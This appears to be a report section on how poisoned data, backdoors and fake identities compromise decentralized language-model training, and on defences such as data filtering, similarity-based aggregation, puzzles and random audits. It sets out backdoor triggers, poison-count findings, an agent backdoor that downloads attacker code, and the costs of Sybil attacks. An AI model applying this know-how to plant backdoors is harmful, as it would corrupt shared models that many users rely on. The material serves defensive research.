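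This should also stop the overlong answers, which none of the other checks did, because the attacker could no longer generate many answers and pick the longest. If nodes chose their own seeds, the attacker could still do so by trying many seeds.

Small rounding differences mean that two machines with the same model and seed don't always produce the same text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens still matched, which was enough to detect a heavily compressed model within 300 tokens. But if up to 2% of tokens differ, an honest 300-token answer could contain six mismatches, and one false digit might go unnoticed among them. Exact reproduction would solve this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that achieves it, but only on fixed types of GPU, which would exclude many volunteers from an open network. Blagoev and colleagues expect exact reproduction to be a perfect defence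 when all nodes hold the same model, but did not build it.

None of this works if the nodes train different models. *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up, presents a training method for such mixed networks. It discards answers that are very unlikely under the receiving model, but only if they scored below their group's average. It keeps high-scoring answers, however unlikely, because the model can learn something new from them. A poisoned answer with the right result would therefore pass this filter. The method also gives less weight to tokens that are much less likely under the receiving model than under the sending model. This might weaken an attack, but it relies on probabilities that the sender reports. The experiments measured only how well the models learned and included no hostile nodes.

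## How does poisoned local data reach the shared model?

A node that trains on bad examples can harm the shared model while following every rule of the network. Its software takes the right number of steps, computes each gradient correctly and sends the true result. The fault is in the training text, which may come from someone who has never had access to the machine.

### From a bad example to a bad update

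Suppose a software company joins a network that fine-tunes a shared chatbot, and uses its customers' past conversations as training data. An attacker can reach the model through the company:

1. He opens an ordinary customer account and leaves behind conversations that pair a certain phrase with the answer he wants.
2. The company adds the conversations to its training data.
3. The company's node trains on them, so the wanted answer becomes more likely after the phrase.
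4. The node sends its update, and averaging carries part of that change into the shared model.

The company is a victim in this case, and nothing on its machine has malfunctioned. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, argue that research on federated learning has largely overlooked such victims because it assumes that honest participants hold clean data. Many developers train on user conversations, crowd-sourced text or datasets from third parties, and the researchers estimate that planting examples in such sources costs no more than $100. If several participants draw on the same source, one attacker can poison data for all of them without controlling any participant.

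### Assigned text and private data

In a run like Covenant-72B, the organisers choose the text and tell each node which part to train on. The public text they collect may already contain poison. Decentralization adds little to this risk, since a company with its own data centre would probably collect much the same text.

The text can also change after the organisers hand it out. To protect honest owners from intruders, the organisers can publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Each node checks its copy against the hash before training. A hostile owner can skip this check, so the organisers also have to test whether each update fits the assigned text.

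Neither check works if the data is private. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 to train open models across institutions and countries that keep control of their own data. AI Alliance's *the week ai sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes a plan for dozens of nodes to train on data that legally cannot leave its country, then merge their updates into a shared model. According to AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026), four sites had trained and tuned shared models by 1 September, exchanging only model weights. BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia took part.

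Because each node must keep its data local, other members can't inspect it. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* that nobody can audit what went into an update. Repeating a node's work would require the same data, which the node is not allowed to share.

### Kinds of poisoned data

Label flipping means attaching wrong answers to genuine examples, such as marking spam as harmless. It usually makes a model worse at its task. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is training on answers that developers have taught the model to avoid. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes participants who run standard fine-tuning on such data so that the shared model loses some of its safety training.

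Backdoor examples pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants, and the rest of the data stays normal. The trigger can be a nonsense string or a common word. Zhao, Hu and Liu found that "Firstly" worked about as well as strings like "cf" and "mn". A filter that looks for odd strings would miss a common word like "Firstly".

Edge-case backdoors, introduced in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), use rare but genuine inputs instead of an added trigger. These inputs look easy to classify. For example, a model that sorts film reviews might learn to rate every review of one obscure film as negative. Ordinary tests contain few such inputs, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. They are also rare in training data, so honest nodes have few correct examples to undo the damage. The paper reports successful attacks on image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis, and gives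 a mathematical argument that a defender with realistic computing time is unlikely to detect a backdoor in the general case.

### Can poisoned data do everything a false update can?

A false update can achieve anything that poisoned data can, because an attacker can train on the poisoned data himself and send the result. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this direction trivial. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, poisoned data can also achieve anything that a false update can. This is less obvious, since honest training on real examples seems to restrict what a node can send.

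In their setting, each participant trains its own local model, and a penalty pulls the local models and a shared global model towards one another. The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the global model to reach a particular target. If he can get it there by sending false gradients, then some dataset would bring it as close to the target as he likes through honest training. This requires that

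- each participant's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys
- the learning rate stays constant
- the attacker's false gradients settle towards a fixed value
- a participant who supplies enough data consistent with some model ends up with nearly that model, whatever data the others hold.

The proof replaces the false gradients with a local model that exerts the same pull, then replaces that model with data. Let t be the target, g the value at which the false gradients settle, and λ × ‖global − local‖² the penalty. The required local model is

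θ = t − g / (2λ)

Suppose nine honest participants have so much data that their local values for one parameter stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global value to be 1. With λ = 1, each honest participant's gradient is 2, so the attacker's gradient g must be −18 to balance them, which requires a local value of θ = 10. The attacker can reach this value by training on enough examples in which the answer is ten times the input. The global value is then the average of nine zeros and a ten, which is 1.

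Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, aiming to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. About 2,000 crafted examples were effective against ten honest participants with 60,000 examples between them. The crafted images started as random ones, so a person checking the data would probably have noticed they weren't digits. A different penalty, which limits how much any one participant can influence the shared model, stopped the version of the attack that used false gradients.

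Deep neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. The researchers say their theory covers only the last layer of such a network, and only if the other layers stay fixed. The equivalence is therefore unproven for large language models, though it is still a reason for caution. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, attackers who only poisoned their data needed at least 50 times as many participants as those who altered their updates.

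### How few documents are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that an attack's success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of that data, which made large models look safe because they train on so much text.

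The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller models also trained on half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document began normally and turned into gibberish after a trigger. An attack counted as successful if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

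The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The number of poisoned examples also largely determined success when the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another experiment, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

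These behaviours are simple, and the team pre-trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the fine-tuning developers do before release. When they continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned the pre-training text of models with up to four billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent ran a command that would download and execute the attacker's program.

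| Model size | Prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The trigger for these figures was a certain kind of file path that occurs in ordinary use. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in the agent's input, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The models kept their normal abilities in both cases, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

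The poison in these tests made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents.

### Would 250 documents survive local steps and averaging?

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. If 20 nodes share a run of 1.1 trillion tokens equally, each node trains on 55 billion. The poisoned share of one node's data would be

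420,000 / 55,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00076%

This is about one token in 131,000. Measured against the whole run, the share is 0.00004%.

Nobody appears to have tested whether so few documents are enough when nodes take many local steps and then average their updates. Both studies used centralized training.

If rounds were as long as Covenant-72B's, a node would need about 4,700 rounds to process its 55 billion tokens. It would process one poisoned document roughly every 19 rounds, and that round's update would also reflect almost 12 million tokens of clean text. The other 19 nodes' updates would then further dilute the poisoned document's effect.

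Averaging alone may do little to stop the attack. Centralized training with a batch 20 times as large would shrink the document's gradient by the same factor, and Souly and colleagues found that a low share of poison in each batch did not prevent the attack. Compression could matter more, because nodes in Covenant-72B send only a small part of each update at a time, so the small effect of one document may arrive late and mixed with other changes. Covenant-72B is also more than five times as large as any model that Souly and colleagues pre-trained.

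Honest training between poisoned documents may weaken the backdoor, but poisoned data in a node's store can keep renewing it. Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 trainers, half of them hostile, who updated a small image classifier one at a time. Two poisoned steps were enough to plant a backdoor, and removing it took about 27 consecutive honest steps. The backdoor kept coming back, and the attack success rate ended at 99.5%.

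The outcome is much less certain with fewer hostile trainers. When 10% of the network's trainers are hostile, the researchers' formulas give a long-run chance of anywhere from almost 0% to 69% that the backdoor is active, depending on how quickly a backdoor forms and fades and whether an honest step erases a partly formed one. The experiment also doesn't include any averaging, so it can't answer the question about the 250 documents.

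### Poisoned participants in federated fine-tuning

Experiments on fine-tuning do combine poisoned data with averaging, but with a far higher share of poison. Zhao, Hu and Liu fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models over 100 rounds. Ten honest participants held question-and-answer data, some of which trained the model to add a malicious link after a trigger. The middle column gives the shares on the assumption that all participants hold equal amounts of data.

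| Where the poison was | Share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of one participant's data | 1% | under 1% |
| 10% of four participants' data | 4% | over 60% |
| 2% of every participant's data | 2% | over 70% |
| 6% or more of every participant's data | 6% or more | about 95% |

Poisoned data spread across all the participants did more damage than twice as much concentrated in four of them. Accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly. With only one affected participant, the attack may have failed because averaging protects the model or because there was too little poisoned data. The researchers did not train a model on the same data in one place for comparison, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

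Whether robust aggregation worked also depended on how many participants had poisoned data. Krum kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half did, because a typical update was still clean. Above half, a typical update contained the backdoor, and all three defences in the test failed.

According to the researchers, the poison spreads so effectively because every affected participant pushes the model in the same direction, while the other differences between their updates partly cancel out. They found that this push, relative to the rest of the combined update, rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then faded. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples no longer produce large gradients, and an affected participant's update looks much like a clean one. A defence that compares updates therefore has the best chance early in training.

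FedGraph, a server-side defence by Chen and colleagues, looks for this kind of agreement. The server compares the directions of all updates, treats the largest group of similarly connected participants as honest and ignores the outliers. When four of the ten participants trained Llama 2 to respond with abuse, FedGraph cut the average attack success rate from 68% to 0%. The hostile participants also enlarged their updates by 20%, so the attacks did not rely on poisoned data alone. Because the defence requires an honest majority, it would not help if most participants had drawn on the same poisoned source.

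In another set of tests, the attackers trained the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. On average, Llama 2 answered 47% of these requests with the trigger and 44% without it. The data had weakened the model's safety training generally rather than planting a hidden behaviour. A routine safety test would reveal this damage, but not who caused it.

A single malicious node did far more harm in Biswas and colleagues' network without a server, partly because it ignored its neighbours' adapters and sent them a purely backdoored one each round. An honest node with poisoned data would average in its neighbours' clean adapters, which would probably weaken the poison it passed on.

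### Screening data on the node

If most participants may hold some poisoned data, it makes sense to filter it on each node before training, but one node may have too little data to establish what is normal. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing filter, GraCeFul, which groups examples by the gradients they produce. When ten participants each ran it on their own data, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples and also discarded many clean ones. The attack success rate after training was still between 22% and 92%.

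ProtegoFed improves on this by letting participants compare their results without sharing any text:

1. Each node computes a gradient for every example, using only a small part of the model, and groups the examples by the patterns in those gradients.
2. It sends the server the centre of its largest group, which is an average and matches no single example.
3. The server groups these centres, discards the outliers and sends back a common centre.
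4. Each node groups its examples again and keeps those in the same group as the common centre.

If most of a node's data is poisoned, the node would treat the poisoned data as normal in step 1. The common centre corrects this error if most other nodes sent good centres.

The researchers tested four kinds of trigger on four datasets. They divided each dataset among 25 participants and poisoned 10% of the data. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. Krum, which had no clean majority to rely on, left the rate above 90% in 12 of them. On one dataset, a filter that deletes suspicious words cut the model's accuracy from about 46% to 10%, and the backdoor still worked.

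These are good results for honest organisations that want to clean their data, but every attack in the tests tried to make the model produce the same fixed sentence with a malicious link. The method relies on a difference between how a model learns one fixed response and how it learns many varied ones, so it might miss a backdoor with varied responses. It also assumes that all participants and the server are honest, and a hostile owner could skip the filter.

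Poisoned data would be much harder to detect in pre-training. A node with 55 billion tokens has about 27 million text sequences, and 250 poisoned documents among them are unlikely to form a visible group. When the groups are not clearly separate, ProtegoFed treats all the data as clean to avoid false alarms.

### Clean data can activate the poison

Screening can fail even when the defender examines the poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that does almost nothing by itself but creates a backdoor when combined with clean data.

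In the main experiment, researchers instructed a model with eight billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained numbers and no German. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model, which can pick up a trait from such data even if the text is unrelated to it. A copy trained only on the 5,000 examples never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, a new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

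Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time, so the extra training was not the cause.

The researchers explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training favours the task. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

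L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added, close to the 72% in the experiment.

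Adding clean data also strengthened the effect of visible poison. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%. In a test more relevant to AI safety, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction encouraging it. Adding clean examples raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

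A company could therefore train a trial model on a new data source, see no effect, approve the source and then get a backdoor when it mixed in its own data. In a decentralized network, the poison and the matching clean data might be on different nodes. It is unknown whether averaging would then produce the same effect, since Clarke and colleagues trained each model on a single mixed dataset. They suggest removing features that identify the source, such as unusual templates, before mixing data, but have not tested this.

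### Provenance records and device monitoring

A provenance record states where each training example came from and who has changed it since. An honest owner can use the record to remove a poisoned source's examples and identify the training rounds they affected, but only after someone discovers the poison. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend that suppliers cryptographically sign their data. A signature proves who supplied the data, but they note that signed data may still be dishonest.

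A hostile owner can even show others his whole dataset and prove that his node computed every step correctly. If the task has no single right answer, as in content moderation, he can also claim that the examples reflect his sincere views. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that excluding him as an outlier may then exclude a genuine minority opinion.

Device monitoring looks for signs of intrusion, such as unknown programs or unexpected changes to files. It could catch someone who breaks into a node and edits its stored text. It would probably miss poisoned data that arrived through normal data collection, because the files change only when the owner expects them to and the training software behaves normally. No published experiment appears to measure how well such monitoring protects a decentralized training run from poisoned data.

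## How do fake identities increase an attacker's influence?

Many defences depend on counting nodes. Krum and the median need an honest majority in the network, and Sentinel needs one in every stage. But in an open network, a node is mostly just a name with a cryptographic key, and one person can create thousands of keys almost for free. Using many fake identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Between 2017 and 2021, one such attacker ran more than 900 malicious servers on Tor, a volunteer network for anonymous browsing.

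### Why a network can't count its members

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) models a network in which computers know each other only through messages. To check a newcomer, a member can ask a trusted authority, test the newcomer directly or rely on the word of members it has already accepted. Douceur proved that, without the authority, testing and vouching cannot reliably keep out fake identities.

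A test has to be something that two machines can do but one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. It can fail in two ways:

- A powerful machine can pass as several weak ones. If the puzzle is easy enough for a home computer, a server with 50 times the power can answer for 50 identities.
- If members test newcomers at different times, one machine can create any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another.

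Vouching has similar problems:

- If q vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker who has obtained q identities can use them to admit as many more as he likes.
- If honest members don't coordinate their tests, he can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 20 honest members and five vouchers required, even a weak machine can obtain four identities.

Members can tell whether identities belong to different machines only if all machines have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of hostile machines in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions. A training run comes closer to meeting the timing condition, because under data parallelism all nodes work on the same round at once. If checkers verified every update, a machine just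 fast enough to do one node's work couldn't also do another's. But the machines' resources would still differ widely.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could completely eliminate fake identities, but notes that the certifying authority must somehow ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity.

### Twenty honest nodes

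Suppose 20 honest nodes train a model and an attacker adds fake nodes. The table shows when the guarantees for robust averaging rules stop applying, and how many GPUs the attacker would need if every node had to provide eight.

| Fakes | Share of a plain average | GPUs at eight per node | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8 | – |
| 3 | 13% | 24 | Centred clipping's guarantee |
| 18 | 47% | 144 | Krum's guarantee |
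| 20 | 50% | 160 | Every rule that only compares updates |

If identities are free, the attacker can reach the last row at almost no cost. Setting Krum or the trimmed mean to tolerate more hostile nodes doesn't help, because the attacker can add more fakes than the organisers planned for. Once the fakes outnumber the honest nodes, a rule that favours the majority will treat the honest updates as outliers.

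With the eight-GPU requirement, the attacker needs 160 GPUs to match the honest nodes. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost about $7,700 a day. He doesn't have to pay for the whole run, since a backdoor planted near the end only has to survive a little more honest training. A week would cost roughly $54,000, which would deter a prankster but not a well-funded group.

Limiting the updates per round means an attacker needs fewer fake identities to supply a given share of them, because each fake that gets a place also keeps an honest node out. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, so ten fakes with 80 GPUs in total would make up half of the round if they got past the validator that chooses the updates.

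The attacker may need far fewer fakes than the table suggests, because not every honest node holds data that counteracts the attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. One fake participant with 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. Two fakes raised this to 96%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Honest participants outnumbered the fakes five to one, but only one honest participant had images of 1s. If only one node in a language model run holds Finnish text, two fakes might be enough to corrupt the model's Finnish.

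### Poisoning, payment and vouching

An attacker can use fake identities just to collect payment. Unlike poisoning, which requires getting updates into the average, this doesn't require changing the model, and even one extra identity can be profitable. For example, the owner of one machine might train once and submit slightly altered copies of the update under three names. The organisers then pay three times for the same work, and that node's data gets three times its proper weight in the average. Gauntlet, the scoring system used for Covenant-72B, tests for such duplicates.

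*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes a payment rule to make duplicates unprofitable. Part of the reward depends on how much new information the combined update contains, so splitting one update among several fakes doesn't increase that part. Each fake would still collect a fixed base payment b, but would also need a deposit S and pay an admission cost C. According to the paper, an extra fake therefore adds

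b − S − C

This is negative whenever the deposit is at least as large as the base payment. But the calculation counts the deposit as money spent. If the network returns deposits to nodes that pass its checks, an extra fake identity gains the attacker b − C, so splitting is profitable as long as the base payment exceeds the admission cost.

Fake identities can also approve one another's work as validators, accuse honest nodes or vote to admit more fakes. A network can respond by giving more weight to members with a good record. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports that, under a Sybil attack, weighting votes by reputation led to more accurate judgments of new model versions than weighting them by deposits or requiring five seconds of computing per new identity. However, every newcomer in that test started with a reputation of 0.5. If established nodes count for 1 and newcomers for 0.5, it takes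 41 fakes instead of 21 to outvote 20 honest nodes. An attacker who can create identities for free can therefore still win by adding more of them, unless newcomers start with a weight of zero.

### Fakes that only know the shared model

Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that free software can imitate many phones on a single computer. They used such fakes to challenge Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that large federated networks are fairly safe from poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that an attacker has to break into real phones, which is expensive.

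In Cao and Gong's attack, the fake participants have no training data, only the shared model that the server sends to the participants it selects. The attacker chooses a useless model, such as one with random parameters, and every fake participant sends an enlarged update that pulls the shared model towards it. Because the target stays the same, the effects of these updates add up over successive rounds. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the last change to the model, did little damage against robust aggregation rules. Cao and Gong suspect that the effects of these simpler attacks cancelled out over time.

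In tests with 1,000 honest participants, ten fakes were enough to reduce models trained with plain averaging to random guessing on all three datasets. The trimmed mean held up better, but on a dataset of shopping records, 100 fakes still lowered accuracy by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. This happened even though the fakes were far from a majority and the rule was set to drop as many values at each end as there were fakes. Adding a size limit on updates didn't solve the problem. On pictures of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack.

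Selecting participants at random didn't help either, because 100 fakes among 1,100 participants appear in nearly every round of reasonable size.

These tests used small classifiers, and the damage was obvious from their accuracy. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls this the simplest attack of its kind because it requires little knowledge or skill. All the fakes in a round send the same update, so a server that looks for duplicates should detect them easily. Cao and Gong did not test such a defence.

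### Suspicious agreement

Fung and colleagues had already proposed one, called FoolsGold. Whereas Krum distrusts updates that differ from the rest, FoolsGold distrusts updates that are too similar. It assumes that honest participants have different data, while fakes all work towards the same goal. The server

1. adds up all the updates that each node i has sent so far, giving a total Hᵢ
2. compares the directions of every two totals, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones
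3. gives each node the weight αᵢ = 1 − (its highest similarity to any other node)
4. rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, and pushes very low weights down to zero.

If two fake nodes have a similarity of 0.95, each starts with a weight of 0.05, which is then reduced to zero. Otherwise, an attacker could make up for the small weight by adding more fakes. Another correction protects honest nodes that happen to resemble a fake.

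In one test, FoolsGold stopped 990 fake participants that were attacking a network with ten honest ones. Comparing updates can't protect against a hostile majority if the attackers can send anything, but these fakes all trained on the same kind of poisoned data, which made them detectable.

Fakes that vary their updates are harder to catch. Fung and colleagues had pairs of fakes add noise that made their updates look different but cancelled out in the sum. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters and failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. However, comparing too few parameters made honest nodes look like fakes and reduced accuracy. Fakes can also send poisoned updates only when their recent behaviour looks different enough from each other's. In the most cautious version of this attack, the attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest node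 that opposed the attack. This makes the attack harder to plan but adds little cost if identities are free.

FoolsGold can also punish honest nodes. In a test on network intrusion records, it wrongly reduced the influence of an honest participant because its updates resembled a lone attacker's. Honest updates in large language model training may be much more alike. Suppose that after one training step, the part of an update that honest nodes share is as large as the random part. Two honest updates then have a similarity of 0.5. Over 30 steps, the shared part grows 30-fold and the random part by only √30, so the similarity rises to

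30² / (30² + 30) ≈ 0.97

Each honest node would start with a weight of only 0.03, while a single attacker with an unusual update would keep a weight close to 1 and, after rescaling, control almost the entire average. Fung and colleagues did not see this effect when they gave all honest participants the same mixture of data, probably because each update came from at most 50 examples, which made it very noisy. To catch lone attackers, they recommend combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which worked in one test on digits. But if honest updates are nearly identical, FoolsGold would reject the same updates that Multi-Krum is most likely to keep.

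Privacy protection also conflicts with detecting fake identities. FoolsGold can't work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. The noise participants add to protect their data also makes fakes harder to detect, according to *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020).

### Comparing nodes without a server

In a network without a server, each node sees only its neighbours' models. An attacker can spread out fake nodes so that no honest node has two of them as neighbours, which would let it notice that their models are similar. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, designed SybilWall to counter this. Nodes pass on signed records of the models that other nodes have sent, so a node can compare a neighbour with participants elsewhere in the network. The signatures prevent a fake from altering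 someone else's record.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes on four image datasets. When each honest node had an average of four connections to fake identities, most averaging rules failed, but SybilWall and FoolsGold stopped the attacks. With one such connection each, SybilWall stopped attacks that used mislabelled data, but the success rate of a backdoor kept rising slowly. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training as soon as accuracy stops improving, before the backdoor becomes fully effective.

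Adding fake identities made attacks against SybilWall less successful, because each one gave it more to compare. An attacker would do better with few fake identities or none, and SybilWall doesn't stop an attacker who uses none. Combining it with a median-based rule reduced the backdoor's success but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

SybilWall also assumes that creating fake identities doesn't give the attacker more computing power, so the fakes all have to send nearly the same model. But an attacker with enough machines can train a different model for each fake. Mosqueda González and colleagues included SybilWall in their spam-filter tests and found that it couldn't effectively counter poisoning.

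### A puzzle for every update

SyDeLP makes each identity solve a computational puzzle before its update can be considered, rather than trying to recognise fakes. The puzzle's steps must run one after another, so a node can't speed it up by using more chips. The puzzle also depends on the node's key and the latest entry in a shared blockchain, which prevents an attacker from using one solution for two identities or preparing solutions in advance.

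After verifying the puzzles, SyDeLP applies Multi-Krum to the updates. A node whose update passes gets an easier puzzle in the next round, and a rejected node gets a harder one, up to the original difficulty. If D is the original difficulty and Φ the number of times a node has passed, minus rejections, its next puzzle has the difficulty

D × ((T − α) / (T − 1))^Φ

Here T is the number of rounds and α is a security setting. The formula covers an attacker whose fake identities behave well at first and who uses the computing power this saves to add more fakes. If the attacker's computers can solve P full puzzles per round, the attacker can have at most α × P fakes by the end.

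Raising α reduces the puzzle work for loyal nodes, but it also lets the attacker reach more fakes. Suppose P is 20 and T is 100. With α = 2, the attacker reaches 40 fakes, the number that Multi-Krum was set to tolerate in the experiments, and a node with 99 acceptances would still have to do 37% of the original puzzle work. With α = 4, that work falls to 5%, but the attacker could reach 80 fakes.

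The experiments did not test this trade-off. The researchers fixed the number of hostile nodes at 33 and left the blockchain and the patient attacker to future work. The results show how well Multi-Krum works against 33 hostile nodes, but not whether the puzzles would keep the number that low. The researchers also assume that an attacker has limited computing power, but a rich attacker could solve many puzzles at once on many processors. Solving the puzzles also contributes nothing to training.

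### Random audits and a probation period

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined random checks, bans and an entry requirement in which newcomers compute gradients instead of solving puzzles. Their network has no trusted machine. The training data is public, and a published random number determines which examples each node uses, so anyone can repeat a node's work. In each step:

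1. Every node computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it.
2. The nodes divide up the parameters, and each combines everyone's values for its own part, using centred clipping. A separate test reveals whether a node has combined its part incorrectly.
3. The nodes jointly draw a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects one or more validators and a node for each to check.
4. Each validator repeats the selected node's work and accuses it if the result doesn't match the hash.
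5. All the other nodes repeat the same work. If the accusation is true, they ban the accused node. If it is false, they ban the validator.

With n nodes, m validators per step and a hostile share δ, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular node is about

m × (1 − δ) / n

With 16 nodes, seven of them hostile, and one validator, an attacking node has a 3.5% chance of being caught at each step. A node that attacks constantly would therefore last about 28 steps on average. Centred clipping limits the damage it can do in that time.

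The researchers tested this with an image classifier trained on 16 nodes, seven of them hostile. One validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except Baruch and colleagues' small coordinated shifts, which required two. Using two validators took an eighth of the network's computing power. In a larger test, the researchers trained the small language model ALBERT-large on 64 machines, 31 of them hostile. With four validators, the network banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and training then caught up with an undisturbed run. All these attacks were attempts to sabotage training. An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor before being banned, without causing a visible drop in the model's performance.

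A ban also has little effect if the node's owner can return under a new identity. Sentinel's violation counts and the update histories used by worker momentum and FoolsGold have the same weakness, because a new identity starts with a clean record. If identities are free, a banned attacker can immediately begin another 28 steps.

Gorbunov and colleagues make newcomers work before they gain any influence. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but the network uses them only for checking. Its updates start to count after it has passed a set number of random checks, and a single wrong or missing result gets it banned. To avoid overwhelming the validators, the network admits at most one newcomer for every two trusted nodes at a time.

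Repeated checks make it hard to run several fake identities on one GPU. Suppose an attacker divides its GPU time equally between two identities and sends made-up results for whichever one isn't computing. If each identity is checked 10 times (T = 10), it has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about one in 1,000, of passing every check, and the chance that both pass is about one in a million. The attacker does better by running one identity honestly, so its influence depends on how much computing power it has, not how many identities it uses.

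The rule also makes a ban harder to recover from. Passing one check takes as long, on average, as an attacking node lasts before someone checks it, so an attacker must do honest work for about T times as long as he can then attack. In the 16-node example with T = 10, he would have to compute correct gradients for about 284 steps before each 28-step attack, and the network would check those gradients but not add them to the model.

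Gorbunov and colleagues concede that the organisers can never permanently exclude such an attacker. They call the entry rule a heuristic because their proofs cover only a fixed list of nodes. The rule also assumes that hostile owners have less than half the total computing power. An attacker who returns shortly before the end of a run may not care about another ban.

### What should it cost to join?

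Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, divide defences into certification, tests of resources and the use of social networks. Social networks are of little use when the participants are strangers, so training networks mainly have to choose among the following entry costs:

| Entry cost | What it stops | Whom it excludes | How a rich attacker fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | Anonymous fakes, if the organisers check applicants carefully | People without a known employer or reputation | Has to deceive or bribe someone, or hijack an approved machine |
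| Deposit | Large numbers of fakes from attackers with little money | Contributors who can't afford to tie up money | Can pay for many identities, and gets the money back if nobody catches him |
| Proven computation | Many identities sharing one machine | Owners of small or slow machines | Can rent more machines |
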